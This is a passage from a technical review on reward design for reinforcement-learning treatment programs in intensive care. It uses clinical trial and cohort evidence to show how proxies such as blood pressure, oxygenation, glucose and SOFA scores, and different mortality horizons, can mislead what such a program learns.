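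López and colleagues then tested whether the drug improved survival in *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004). They enrolled 797 patients in 124 units, treated them for up to 7 or 14 days and aimed for a MAP between 70 and 90. By day 28, 259 of 439 patients on the drug had died (59%), against 174 of 358 on placebo (49%). The organisers stopped the trial early after an independent safety board reviewed the data. Heart failure, low cardiac output and high blood pressure in the lungs accounted for most of the difference in adverse events. Compared with the placebo group, a larger share of deaths in the treated group were from cardiovascular causes and a smaller share were from multiple organ failure.

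With a terminal reward of ±100, the average return would have been −18 with 546C88 and about +3 without it, so a reward based on survival correctly ranks the drug below no drug. A reward for keeping MAP in range with little norepinephrine would probably reverse that ranking, and a reward based on SOFA might too. A patient on more than 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine has 4 circulation points on the original SOFA scale. If 546C88 allows her doctors to stop the norepinephrine and her MAP stays at 70, she has 0 points, because the scale counts only a few standard drugs and 546C88 is not one of them.

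How much this matters depends on the weights. Under the 2017 formula, a patient who comes off norepinephrine gains 0.5 points over one who stays on it, while ten more deaths per 100 patients subtract about 3.1. Under the weights of Wang and colleagues, she gains 4 points immediately and another 0.4 in every later window. The deaths subtract 5.2 points, so the drug would score higher after four more windows. This calculation leaves out lactate and applies only to patients who come off norepinephrine completely, but it uses a real difference in mortality.

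The drug may have caused harm through its other effects, since nitric oxide also keeps small vessels open, or by tightening the vessels too far, so the result does not show that higher blood pressure itself kills. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* suggests that excessive tightening was the likely cause. It also describes the TRIUMPH trial, which tested the same compound, under the name tilarginine, in 398 patients whose hearts were failing. Blood pressure rose, but patients did no better, and the organisers stopped the trial because it was unlikely to show a benefit. A different approach removes nitric oxide from the blood after the body has made it. According to *A new perspective on NO pathway in sepsis and ADMA lowering*, a trial of one such substance found signs of higher mortality in patients with a SOFA score above 13. Drugs of this kind have repeatedly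 raised blood pressure without improving survival.

### How much pressure is enough

Programs that treat sepsis mostly choose doses of norepinephrine, which works differently from 546C88. In *Association of arterial blood pressure and vasopressor load with septic shock mortality*, Dünser, Ruokonen and colleagues (2009) analysed the 290 patients in López's trial who had received the placebo and standard vasopressors and whose average MAP during shock was at least 70 mmHg. Among these patients, higher pressure was not associated with better survival (relative risk of death 0.99 per extra mmHg, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.04), but a higher vasopressor dose was associated with more deaths (relative risk 1.83 on a logarithmic dose scale).

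The second finding is weaker than it looks, because sicker patients need more norepinephrine to reach the same pressure. Dünser and colleagues adjusted for age and a severity score, but they acknowledge that the score may not capture how badly the circulation was failing. Nobody randomised these patients to different pressures, so this part of the evidence has the same weakness as hospital records. The analysis also leaves out the 68 patients whose MAP averaged less than 70 mmHg, so it cannot show the level below which MAP is too low. Dünser and colleagues cite two earlier observational studies that put this level at 60 and 65 mmHg. They also cite two small experiments in which raising MAP from 65 to 85 mmHg with norepinephrine improved neither kidney function nor blood flow to the skin and gut, although another study found better oxygen delivery at higher pressures.

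This suggests a reward that rises steeply up to a MAP of about 65 mmHg and is flat above it, as in the low-pressure version of *MedGym*. A reward proportional to MAP would reward a program for using more norepinephrine to raise MAP from 75 to 90 mmHg, where this analysis finds no benefit. The range in EZ-Vent, 70 to 80 mmHg, would penalise a MAP of 66 mmHg, for which the placebo group provides no evidence either way.

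### Breath size and oxygen

A patient with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) has inflamed lungs that fill with fluid and take up too little oxygen. Doctors used to set the ventilator to large breaths of 10 to 15 mL per kilogram of body weight, which open more of the lung but may injure it by stretching. *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), a trial by a group of American hospitals called the ARDS Network, randomised 861 patients to an initial breath size of 12 or 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight, with a lower limit on lung pressure in the 6 mL group.

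Mortality was 39.8% with large breaths and 31.0% with small breaths, so the smaller breaths saved about one patient in eleven. Patients given small breaths also averaged 12 of the first 28 days off the ventilator, compared with 10 for patients given large breaths.

Early oxygen measurements favoured the large breaths. Relias Media's *Ventilation with Lower Tidal Volume Reduces ARDS Mortality* reports that oxygen pressure in the blood was similar in the two groups, but that patients on small breaths needed more inspired oxygen and more PEEP on days 1 and 3, so their P/F ratios were lower. A program rewarded for the P/F ratio over the first three days would have learned to prefer large breaths, even though they killed more patients. A terminal reward of ±100 would have favoured small breaths, with average returns of 38 for small breaths and 20 for large ones. Ventilator-free days, which IntelliLung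 uses as part of its reward, would also have favoured small breaths.

Other ARDS treatments also show that better oxygenation does not always mean lower mortality. *Setting the optimal positive end-expiratory pressure* reports that higher PEEP schedules improved oxygenation in several trials without changing mortality. Patients with a P/F ratio of 200 or less at the start may be an exception, since pooled data from three trials showed lower mortality with higher PEEP in that group. *Personalized Respiratory Support in ARDS* reports that turning patients onto their front for at least 16 hours at a time improves oxygenation and lowers mortality, which a pooled analysis of eight trials with 2,129 patients confirmed. It also reports that inhaled nitric oxide improves oxygenation, but 13 trials with 1,243 patients found no gain in survival, and the drug increased the risk of kidney damage.

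| Treatment for ARDS | Oxygenation | Mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller breaths | Worse in the first days | Lower |
| Higher PEEP | Better | No overall difference |
| Lying face down | Better | Lower |
| Inhaled nitric oxide | Better | No difference |

Ranking the treatments by P/F ratio would put smaller breaths last, although they are one of the two treatments in the table that save lives. One explanation is that few patients with ARDS now die from lack of oxygen, as *Unsuccessful and Successful Clinical Trials in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* notes. A treatment can therefore raise oxygen levels without affecting the usual causes of death. Lying face down raises oxygen levels, but it also spreads each breath more evenly through the lungs, which reduces the strain on them. The reduced strain, rather than the rise in oxygen, may explain the lower mortality.

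The ratio also depends on the ventilator settings at the time of measurement. *Prognostic factors in the acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports that several studies found no independent link between death and the ratio at the onset of ARDS. In a study of 452 patients, the ratio separated high from low risk much better when measured 24 hours after onset under standard settings, with PEEP of at least 10 and at least 50% oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues, whose program sets both oxygen and PEEP, rewarded a change in the ratio whatever the settings were. A designer could instead follow the 452-patient study and reward changes only between measurements at similar settings, which would remove the jumps that the settings cause. The ratio would still have favoured large breaths, though, if these really did improve oxygen uptake for a few days.

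### Blood glucose on target

A trial of a target comes closer to testing a reward than a drug trial does, because it sets the number to reach and lets the doses vary. SEPSISPAM and the 65 Trial tested blood pressure targets. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK compared resuscitation guided by lactate with resuscitation guided by capillary refill, the time colour takes to return to a fingertip after it is pressed. Trials of glucose targets show that a target can seem well supported and later prove harmful.

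Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose, and those with higher levels die more often. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes trials that used insulin to lower it. In a 2001 trial of 1,548 surgical patients at one hospital, tight control, which meant keeping glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, reduced complications and deaths. A second trial at the same hospital, with 1,200 medical patients, found fewer complications but no fewer deaths. Many professional organisations then recommended tight control, and hospitals adopted it quickly. Another trial, VISEP, stopped early after 488 patients with severe sepsis because tight control caused too many episodes of low glucose.

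In the far larger NICE-SUGAR trial (2009), 27.5% of patients died within 90 days under tight control and 24.9% under looser control (odds ratio 1.14, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28), according to *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome*, which gives the result for 6,104 patients. If that estimate is right, tight control caused about one extra death for every 38 patients. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* reports that the blood glucose targets were 81 to 108 mg/dL and 140 to 180 mg/dL, and that guidelines changed in 2009.

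The trials of 2001 and 2009 contradict each other less than their main results suggest, because they used different comparison groups. *Strict glycemic control to prevent surgical site infections in gastroenterological surgery* notes that the earlier trial compared tight control with a target of 180 to 200 mg/dL. Tight control may do less harm than levels near 200 but more than levels between 140 and 180. The patients and hospitals also differed. But if the safest range does lie in the middle, it cannot be found by a single trial that compares the two extremes, or by a reward that counts every step towards normal as an improvement.

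The tight glucose target probably did harm by causing low glucose. *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* reports mortality in NICE-SUGAR of 23.5% among patients who never had low glucose, 28.5% among those with at least a moderate episode (40 to 70 mg/dL) and 35.4% among those with a severe one (below 40). Patients were not randomised to these groups, and those with failing livers or kidneys are both more prone to low glucose and more likely to die anyway. The randomised comparison establishes that the tight target did harm, but it is uncertain how much of that harm was due to low glucose.

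Tan and colleagues' feeding reward has a sensible glucose target by this standard, 100 to 180 mg/dL. Outside that range, it penalises low and high values equally if they are the same distance from the middle. Glucose values of 40 and 240 mg/dL are both 100 mg/dL from the middle, and each scores −2.6. The experience with tight control is a reason to penalise low values more steeply.

The same history is a reason to be cautious about rewards that enforce guidelines. SepsisAgent loses 10 points for violating current sepsis guidelines. A similar program for insulin, built a few years before NICE-SUGAR, would have lost points for leaving a patient at 150 mg/dL, where patients turned out to do better.

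### SOFA across 87 trials

These cases might be exceptions that people remember because they were surprising. A fairer test collects all the trials that measured both a proxy and deaths, whatever they found. *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials* (de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues, 2017) did this for SOFA. It found 87 usable trials, half of which had 64 patients or fewer. Severe sepsis or septic shock was the subject of 40% of the trials.

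For each trial, the researchers used the logarithm of the odds ratio for death and the difference in SOFA between the treatment and control groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They then fitted a line through the trials, giving more weight to those that measured mortality precisely. If SOFA were a perfect surrogate, all the trials would lie on a rising line, apart from chance variation.

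| SOFA measure | Trials | Slope (95% confidence interval) | Share of mortality effects explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.75) | 3% |
| Change from the starting score | 25 | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.14) | 32% |

Treatments that improved the change in SOFA thus tended to reduce deaths, which is the best support for any proxy in these trials. This result is relevant to the sepsis formulas because their total reward for changes in SOFA depends on the last score minus the first, the measure in the bottom row of the table. Wang and colleagues also penalise the level of the score in every window, which amounts to rewarding a low average. Only three of the trials reported an average SOFA score, too few for de Grooth and colleagues to analyse.

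The advantage of the change over the fixed-day score is less certain than it appears from the 32% and 3%. The two slopes have wide, overlapping confidence intervals and come largely from different trials. Randomised groups start with similar scores on average, so subtracting the starting score should make little difference. When De Grooth and colleagues added the difference in starting scores between groups to the analysis of fixed-day scores, the fit did not improve. Something else about the 25 trials may therefore explain part of the gap, although they resembled the others in size, quality and date.

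Part of the association may also come from how researchers score patients who have died. De Grooth and colleagues point out that researchers have to choose this score, and recommend either 24 or the last score before death. Using 24 means that deaths directly raise the average SOFA score. If five more patients in 100 die who would otherwise have scored 6, the average rises by 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 points, even if the treatment doesn't affect anyone else's organs. Researchers explained how they had handled deaths in only a few of the trials. Excluding patients who died is no better, because the scores then describe only the survivors.

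The slope can also give designers a trial-based estimate, which they have lacked, of how much mortality changes with each SOFA point. De Grooth and colleagues state that a difference of one point corresponds to an odds ratio for death of 2. This seems too large. Their slope is per standard deviation, and they report a standard deviation of 2.64, so one point is 0.38 of a standard deviation. The odds ratio is then e^(0.70 × 0.38), or about 1.3. Starting from a mortality of 28%, the median in these trials, a fall of one point would go with a mortality of about 23%, not the 16% implied by an odds ratio of 2. The confidence interval for the slope gives a range of 20% to 26%.

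By this estimate, one SOFA point is worth about 5 percentage points of mortality. A one-point fall in SOFA earns the same reward as a 0.4 percentage point drop in mortality in the 2017 formula, and a 2 percentage point drop in the formula of Wang and colleagues. Both formulas also reward survival, so giving SOFA its full value would count the same benefit twice, and the gap from the estimate does not show that either weight is too low. A reward based on SOFA alone would avoid this double counting, but it would miss the two thirds of the mortality effects that the change in SOFA does not explain.

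Trial researchers accept such an imperfect measure because it allows smaller trials. Detecting a difference of one SOFA point takes 110 patients per group, while detecting a fall in mortality from 28% to 23% takes almost 1,200 by the usual formula. *The SOFA score* notes that the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in organ-failure scores as an endpoint in exploratory sepsis trials, which are used to decide which treatments deserve a larger trial. De Grooth and colleagues also see organ failure as worth preventing in itself, because mortality depends heavily on age and chronic illness, which intensive care cannot change. They still advise every trial with SOFA as its main endpoint to report deaths and the share of the mortality effect that SOFA explains.

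### When a proxy is safer

A proxy is more trustworthy if the treatment affects survival mainly through it, and if trials of similar treatments have found that the proxy and survival improve together. Neither condition is enough alone. Blocking nitric oxide was a plausible treatment because it raises blood pressure, and low blood pressure starves organs of oxygen, but trials did not show that it improved survival. Placing patients face down improved both oxygen levels and survival in trials, but this does not show that inhaled nitric oxide improves survival, because it raises oxygen levels by another route. A marker can also meet Prentice's criteria for one treatment and fail them for another.

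This is a serious restriction for a learning program. A trial supports a proxy for one treatment, but a reward applies it to every action the program can take, and the program looks for the action that improves the proxy most. Suppose trials have tested a mild vasopressor that cuts the share of patients with a low MAP from 60% to 40% and has no other effect. With the invented mortality figures used earlier, deaths fall from 38% to 32%, and MAP looks like an excellent surrogate. If the program can also choose the drug that strains the heart, it will do so because 70% of patients have an adequate MAP on that drug, compared with 60% on the mild one, even though 41% will die.

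Restricting the program's actions reduces this danger. A program that can only adjust norepinephrine within the range tested in trials has fewer ways to raise blood pressure harmfully than one that can combine several drugs at any dose. The reward can be limited to the range where evidence supports the proxy, with no extra reward for raising MAP above 65 mmHg or lowering glucose below 140 mg/dL. The reward can also include measurements of side effects found in trials, such as cardiac output for a drug that constricts blood vessels, if the records contain them. Few records contain cardiac output, and measuring it in López's trial required a pulmonary artery catheter.

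A learned policy might also do better than the trial protocols, which applied the same target to everyone in a group. If high PEEP helps patients with very poor oxygenation and harms others, the average effect can be zero, and a policy that gave high PEEP only to the patients it helps would save lives. The policy would have to learn this distinction from deaths rather than from a reward for oxygenation, because oxygen levels may rise in both groups.

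## Follow-up studies and deaths after discharge

López and colleagues counted deaths up to day 28 in their trial of 546C88, while the NICE-SUGAR researchers counted them up to day 90. Designers of survival rewards also have to choose a cut-off. If a patient leaves intensive care on day 8 and dies at home on day 40, the program receives the full reward when only deaths in intensive care count, and the full penalty when all deaths within 90 days count.

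### Where and when a death counts

*Assessment of hemoglobin-to-red cell distribution width ratio to predict all-cause mortality* (2026) reports deaths at several end points for about 28,800 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. It gives most results separately for two groups of patients, and the table combines the two groups.

| End point | Patients who died | Used in the reward by |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 11.3% | Raghu, Wang (2022) and Xu, each with colleagues |
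| Death in hospital | 15.4% | EZ-Vent |
| Death within 28 days | 19.8% | – |
| Death within 90 days | 27.3% | Komorowski's group, Shirali and colleagues |

Deaths in intensive care make up only 42% of deaths within 90 days. If the reward is based only on deaths in intensive care, 16% of all the patients count as survivors even though they die within 90 days.

Clinical trials most often measure mortality at 28 days, which is also the basis for regulatory approval in the United States, according to *Mortality as a Measure of Treatment Effect in Clinical Trials*, a talk from the Society of Critical Care Medicine. For acute respiratory distress syndrome, *Clinical relevance of timing of assessment of ICU mortality* defends counting only deaths in intensive care within 28 days. For sepsis, 28 days looks too short. In *Landmark survival as an end-point for trials in critically ill patients*, Taori,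 Ho and colleagues (2009) followed 111 Australian patients with sepsis, 40 of whom died within six months. Of these deaths, 70% came within 28 days and 93% within 90 days. Among injured patients, 18 of the 19 deaths came within 28 days. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend following sepsis patients for at least 90 days, although their cohort was small.

### How many patients die later

Deaths continue well beyond day 90. In *The impact of community-acquired critical sepsis on long-term mortality and morbidity*, Lindström, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) followed 10,072 patients with sepsis whom Swedish emergency departments had sent to intensive care. Of these patients, 32% had died by day 90, 41% by one year and 52% by three years. Among people of the same age, sex and county, the figures were 1%, 3% and 9%.

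Many of the earlier deaths also happen outside hospital. Govindan, Prescott and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size implications of mortality definitions in sepsis*, studied 30,691 patients with sepsis in American veterans' hospitals. Of those who needed intensive care, 24% died in hospital and 37% within 90 days, so about a third of the 90-day deaths came after discharge. The sickest patients more often die before they can leave, so the share was 22% for patients on ventilators and 70% for patients who never needed intensive care.

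The risk after discharge varies greatly between groups of patients:

| Patients who left hospital alive | Died within a year of discharge |
|---|---|
| Dutch intensive-care patients with COVID-19 | 2.5% |
| Patients with sepsis after elective surgery | 13.5% |
| Patients ventilated after an operation for a brain haemorrhage | 14.2% |
| Patients with sepsis, pooled from 43 studies | 16.1% |
| Ventilated patients aged 90 or older | 48.3% |

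The COVID-19 figure comes from *Long-term mortality of Dutch COVID-19 patients admitted to the intensive care medicine* (Wortel, Bakhshi-Raiez and colleagues, 2024). The other figures come, in order, from *The impact of post-operative sepsis on mortality after hospital discharge*, *Association Between Postoperative Pneumonia and Prognosis in Patients With Non‐Traumatic Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026), *Understanding Long-Term Outcomes Following Sepsis* and *Invasive ventilation and mortality in critically ill nonagenarians* (2026).

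Late deaths can be uncommon even after long ventilation. *Validation of the ProVent mortality prediction model* (2026) covers 541 trial participants who spent at least seven days on a ventilator. In the first year 238 of them died, only 22 after the third month. For patients like these, a reward based on 90-day survival would miss few first-year deaths.

Published figures need checking before a designer relies on them. *Trends and Long-Term Mortality in Sepsis* (2026), a study of an Italian region, reports that 49.5% of patients died within six months "after discharge". But for patients with septic shock, it reports 475 deaths in hospital and 472 by six months, so the six-month figure almost certainly includes deaths in hospital.

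### How much of the late mortality is due to sepsis

Patients who get sepsis are often already ill, and some would have died soon anyway. *Late mortality after sepsis* (Prescott, Osterholzer and colleagues, 2016) matched Americans aged 65 or older who had had sepsis with people who had been about equally likely to get it, based on age, chronic illness, wealth, everyday functioning and other characteristics from a national survey. Among those alive after 30 days, 40.4% of the sepsis patients died within two years, compared with 18.3% of matched adults who were not in hospital. The excess of 22 percentage points is just over half of the late deaths among the sepsis patients.

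The excess depends on the comparison group. It fell to 10 points when Prescott and colleagues compared sepsis patients with people in hospital for a less severe infection, which removes much of the effect of being ill enough for admission. It also shrinks with time:

| Time since admission | Odds of death compared with adults not in hospital | Odds of death compared with other infections |
|---|---|---|
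| Days 31–90 | 9.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Days 91–180 | 4.0 times | 1.8 times |
| Day 181 to one year | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Second year | 1.6 times | 1.0 times |

*Long-term Mortality and Hospital Readmissions Among Survivors of Sepsis in Sweden* (Inghammar, Linder and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline in 20,313 intensive-care patients. After the researchers weighted the comparison group to match the sepsis patients' illnesses, income and use of health care, the sepsis patients' death rate was 3.0 times that of the comparison group in months 2 to 12 and 1.8 to 1.9 times as high over the next four years.

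Chronic illness explains a large part of the absolute risk. In Lindström and colleagues' Swedish data, 13% of sepsis patients who were alive at day 90 died before the end of the year, compared with 5% of those who had none of the chronic diseases on a standard list. That 5% is still about seven times the rate in comparable people without sepsis, but some of these patients may have had undiagnosed illnesses. Cancer and cardiovascular disease caused most of the later deaths.

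According to *Understanding Long-Term Outcomes Following Sepsis*, evidence that sepsis itself causes deaths after discharge is limited because of bias and differences that researchers could not adjust for. The paper nevertheless considers the study by Prescott and colleagues well conducted. A designer can reasonably assume that the acute illness causes part of the late mortality, particularly in the first three months, but this leaves open how much of that part depends on the doses given in the first days.

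### When the horizon reverses the choice

The horizon can decide which policy a program prefers. Suppose two invented policies have the following results per 100 patients:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 18 | 20 |
| Deaths after discharge, up to day 90 | 12 | 7 |
| Alive at day 90 | 70 | 73 |
| Average return if hospital deaths count (±100) | 64 | 60 |
| Average return if 90-day deaths count (±100) | 40 | 46 |

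Policy A might use large volumes of fluid, which help two more patients survive the first days but leave others with damaged kidneys or lungs. A reward based on hospital deaths favours policy A by 4 points, while one based on 90-day deaths favours policy B by 6. A later cut-off for counting deaths need not mean heavier discounting, because designers usually attach the survival reward to the last recorded window.

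### Hospices, transfers and decisions to stop treatment

If doctors move a dying patient to a hospice for comfort care on day 9 and she dies on day 12, a reward based on deaths in the hospital counts her treatment as a success.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients die within a month at each of two hospitals. The first hospital sends ten of those 30 to a hospice, while the second has no hospice nearby. Hospital mortality is then 20% at the first and 30% at the second, and the average returns are 60 and 40, although nobody has lived longer. If the first hospital also starts norepinephrine earlier, the program may attribute the 20-point difference to the drug. Counting every hospice discharge as a death would correct this but would mislabel the few patients who live on for months.

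Transfers cause the same problem on a larger scale. Govindan and colleagues calculated 90-day mortality in three ways for the same patients. Mortality was 13.4% counting only deaths in the first hospital, 19.2% after adding deaths in any facility with more intensive care than the patient's previous home, and 26.4% counting deaths anywhere. The difference between the first two figures is nearly 1,800 patients who left the first hospital alive but died in another facility.

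If a reward is based on deaths in intensive care, a move to an ordinary ward can count as a success. In the study of patients aged 90 or older, 155 of the ventilated patients died in intensive care and another 59 died later in the same hospital stay. Wortel and colleagues suggest measuring mortality at a fixed time to remove the effect of differences in discharge policy.

Measuring survival at a fixed date doesn't solve the problem of withdrawn life support. Doctors and families sometimes stop the ventilator or the vasopressor because they expect the patient to die or to survive in a state she would not have wanted. Suppose 100 patients are in the same very poor condition and 20 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from half of them, without being able to tell who would have lived, only 10 survive. The program then learns a value of −80 for this condition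 instead of −60, and the prediction that led to the withdrawals seems correct. Longer follow-up does not correct the estimate, because the patients who died after withdrawal still count as deaths at any later date.

The decision to withdraw treatment also changes what the program learns about doses. In these patients' records, the vasopressor dose drops to zero a few hours before death, so stopping the drug looks lethal. In recovering patients, the same change comes just before discharge. The program can distinguish the two cases only if the state includes the difference, and a change in the aim of care may appear in a doctor's note but not in the blood pressure. A designer could end the trajectory when doctors decide to withdraw treatment, but would then have to choose a reward for that ending. Excluding these patients would remove many of the worst outcomes from the data.

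### Should a policy answer for deaths after discharge?

Xu and colleagues count only deaths in intensive care. They argue that a program cannot control later deaths and that penalizing it for them might teach it to avoid discharging patients.

The argument about discharge is weak. Their three programs set fluids and vasopressors, ventilators or dialysis, and none decides when a patient leaves. A program that did decide would do worse with the reward they prefer. Suppose the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and a patient has a 40% chance of dying within 90 days, wherever she is. If only deaths in intensive care count, and any death would happen there if she stayed, keeping her has an expected return of 20, while discharging her today has a certain return of 100. If all deaths within 90 days count, both choices have an expected return of 20. Counting deaths from admission, wherever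 they happen, removes the incentive to move dying patients elsewhere. A 90-day reward still has a cutoff, so postponing a death from day 89 to day 91 changes the return from −100 to +100.

The argument about control is stronger, because no dose chosen on day 2 can prevent an unrelated cancer death on day 80. But applied strictly, the principle would also exclude many deaths in intensive care, because they also depend on treatment given after the record ends.

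Early treatment can plausibly cause late deaths, for example if too much fluid or too low a blood pressure damages the kidneys and the patient dies of the consequences months later. Prescott and colleagues found higher late mortality in patients who had more failing organs during sepsis, which fits this explanation. It fits less well with the finding by Inghammar and colleagues that the relative increase in late deaths was similar whether patients were more or less severely ill on admission.

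Taori and colleagues report that organ failure still predicted death by day 90, a count that includes all the early deaths, and take this as support for a 90-day end point. When they analysed survival from discharge from intensive care, the number of failed organs no longer clearly predicted how soon sepsis patients died (hazard ratio 1.14, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.41), whereas age and chronic illness did. This analysis had fewer than 90 patients, so it could easily have missed an effect. None of these cohorts compares treatments, so they cannot show how many late deaths different doses would have prevented. A randomised trial that reports deaths both in hospital and at 90 days can show this for the treatments it compares.

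### Noise from late deaths and bias from ignoring them

More data reduce the noise from including late deaths unrelated to the treatment, but not the bias from leaving out late deaths that the treatment caused.

With 100 patients on each of the invented policies A and B, a comparison of hospital deaths would favour A only about 64% of the time, and a comparison of 90-day deaths would favour B only about 68% of the time. With 10,000 patients on each, the hospital comparison would favour A almost every time, although more patients die under A by day 90. More data therefore makes a program that counts only hospital deaths more likely to choose the wrong policy.

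The size of the noise depends on how long the treatment effect lasts. Govindan and colleagues calculated that a trial to detect a treatment that lowers mortality by a fifth would need 4,796 patients if it counted deaths in hospital and 2,080 if it counted all deaths within 90 days, because more deaths give more information. They assumed that the treatment also prevents a fifth of the later deaths. Suppose instead that it prevents a fifth of hospital deaths but has no effect afterwards, and that the patients it saves have the same later risk of death as the others, about 15%. By the usual formula, a trial that counts 90-day deaths would then need about 11,400 patients, more than twice as many as one that counts hospital deaths.

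Late deaths can therefore make learning easier or harder, depending on whether early treatment affects them, which is unresolved. If treatment has no late effect, a 90-day reward wastes data but still ranks the policies correctly when there are enough patients. If it does have a late effect, a reward based on deaths in intensive care can rank them wrongly however many patients there are. This favours the 90-day reward for sepsis where the records allow it. In a small data set, a designer could train on hospital deaths and check the policy against 90-day deaths.

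### What the databases record

The database often determines which deaths a reward can count. Komorowski's group and Shirali and colleagues took 90-day deaths from MIMIC-III, so it evidently covers that period. The study of patients with brain haemorrhages used MIMIC-IV to count deaths up to a year after discharge. eICU, which covers many American hospitals and which Xu and colleagues used for ventilation, records whether patients were alive when they left intensive care and when they left hospital, but no later deaths. AmsterdamUMCdb, which they used for dialysis, has a field for the date of death, but an empty field does not prove that the patient survived. A designer who wants the same survival reward in all these databases therefore cannot use 90-day deaths.

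Roggeveen and colleagues lacked data after discharge, so they used length of stay instead of quality of life. The missing data probably mattered little for deaths. Wortel and colleagues followed similar Dutch COVID-19 patients, whose mortality rose only from 28.1% in hospital to 29.8% a year after admission to intensive care. The gap is serious for quality of life, because two patients who both leave after 20 days may be in very different condition. Critical Care Reviews' *the long journey home* (2026) points out that a lack of beds elsewhere can also delay discharge from intensive care, so a long stay may not mean a slow recovery.

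### Counting days instead of deaths

A yes-or-no reward at day 90 treats a death on day 2 and a death on day 89 as equal. Restricted mean survival time avoids this by averaging the time patients live, up to a limit τ:

RMST(τ) = E[ min(T, τ) ]

where T is the time of death. Park and colleagues cite Rhodes and colleagues (2024) as an example of treatment rules that maximise it. Restricted residual life is the same idea from a later starting point: the average time a patient has left at a given decision, up to the limit. It fits easily into reinforcement learning. If the program earns one point for each day the patient lives and γ is 1, the return from any decision onwards equals the patient's remaining days up to τ.

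The measure's ranking of policies still depends on the time limit. Suppose that under policies A and B, hospital deaths happen on day 10 on average and later deaths on day 50 on average, with every later death after day 30. Up to day 90, patients live 70.8 days on average under A and 71.2 under B. Up to day 30, they live 26.4 days under A and 26.0 under B, so the order reverses. The 90-day order also reverses if the later deaths come on day 70 on average, because A's extra late deaths then take away fewer days. Park and colleagues warn that maximising survival can neglect patients' well-being, and this measure counts a day in a coma as much as a day at home.

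Ventilator-free days, part of IntelliLung's reward, give some weight to recovery. In a common version, researchers count them over 28 days and give 0 to anyone who dies in that time. Suppose 30 of 100 patients die and the survivors average 18 ventilator-free days, for an overall average of 12.6. If 33 patients die under a new treatment but the survivors average 20 days, the overall average rises to 13.4, so the reward would favour the treatment despite three more deaths. Yehya, Harhay and colleagues (2019), in *Reappraisal of Ventilator-Free Days in Critical Care Research*, warn that combining survival and time on the ventilator makes the result hard to interpret.

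Days alive and out of hospital usually cover a longer period and account for readmissions, which are common after sepsis. Inghammar and colleagues counted an average of 4.9 hospital stays over five years, compared with 3.0 in the weighted comparison group. But definitions vary, and Shackleton, Vollam and colleagues set out to review them in *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials*. A patient who moves to a hospice on day 10 and dies on day 30 is credited with 20 days alive and out of hospital, unless the definition gives 0 to everyone who dies. The designer also has to decide whether a nursing home counts as a hospital.

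None of these measures shows whether a patient can wash, dress or think clearly again. Roggeveen and colleagues name quality-adjusted life years as the conventional measure. It multiplies each year of life by a weight, usually 1 for full health and 0 for death, so a year at 0.4 counts for slightly more than five months at 0.9. Using it requires choosing the weights and asking patients about their health. The survey used by Prescott and colleagues asks older Americans about everyday tasks, and more than 90% of participants take part in each round. But the rounds are two years apart, and 56.5% of the sepsis patients died within two years, so many of them would have no later measurement of function. Comparing only the survivors would bring back the problem of how to score patients who die.

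## Rewards learned from clinicians' notes and decisions

Intensive-care doctors constantly weigh survival against organ failure, time on machines and later disability, but rarely assign numbers to these trade-offs. Researchers have tried to infer the numbers in two ways. In inverse reinforcement learning, they look for a reward that would make the treatments clinicians gave the best choice. In preference learning, they start from comparisons, such as a doctor's opinion that one patient's course went better than another's, and look for a reward that ranks the courses in the same order.

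### Inferring goals from doses

The invented pneumonia patient's doctors gave her norepinephrine because her MAP was too low. A reward for survival would explain that decision, but so would a reward for a MAP above 65 mmHg or for following guidelines. Even a reward that is always zero would explain it, because every dose is then equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that researchers have known about this problem from the start, and that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

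Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit an expert's behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. For example, adding potential-based shaping to a reward never changes which dose is best. Many methods allow for the expert's mistakes by assuming that the probability of a dose rises exponentially with its value. The ambiguity remains under this assumption, because the probabilities depend only on the differences in value between doses, which shaping doesn't change.

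*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the candidate rewards lead to the same best policy. But optimizing a reward that makes the recorded doses optimal only reproduces those doses. To improve on clinicians, researchers have to assume that some of the doses were mistakes, and they cannot tell which ones from the doses alone.

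One way to narrow the search is to choose the measurements beforehand and infer only their weights. Yu and Huang (2023) did this in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, using data from 14,012 patients in MIMIC-III. Their reward is a weighted sum of tanh-transformed changes in several measurements. They took SOFA, qSOFA (a short bedside version of SOFA), MAP and lactate from the definitions of sepsis and septic shock. They then added oxygen pressure in the blood and prothrombin time, which shows how slowly the blood clots, because a decision-tree method identified these two as most important for mortality.

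The best combination used MAP, lactate and the two added measurements. Its policy had an estimated mortality of 11.3%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians and 17.2% for a policy trained on MAP and lactate alone. Yu and Huang read these figures off a curve relating the estimated values of recorded states and treatments to the share of patients who died. High values on such a curve mostly belong to patients who were less ill, so the curve does not show that a dose with a higher value would prevent deaths.

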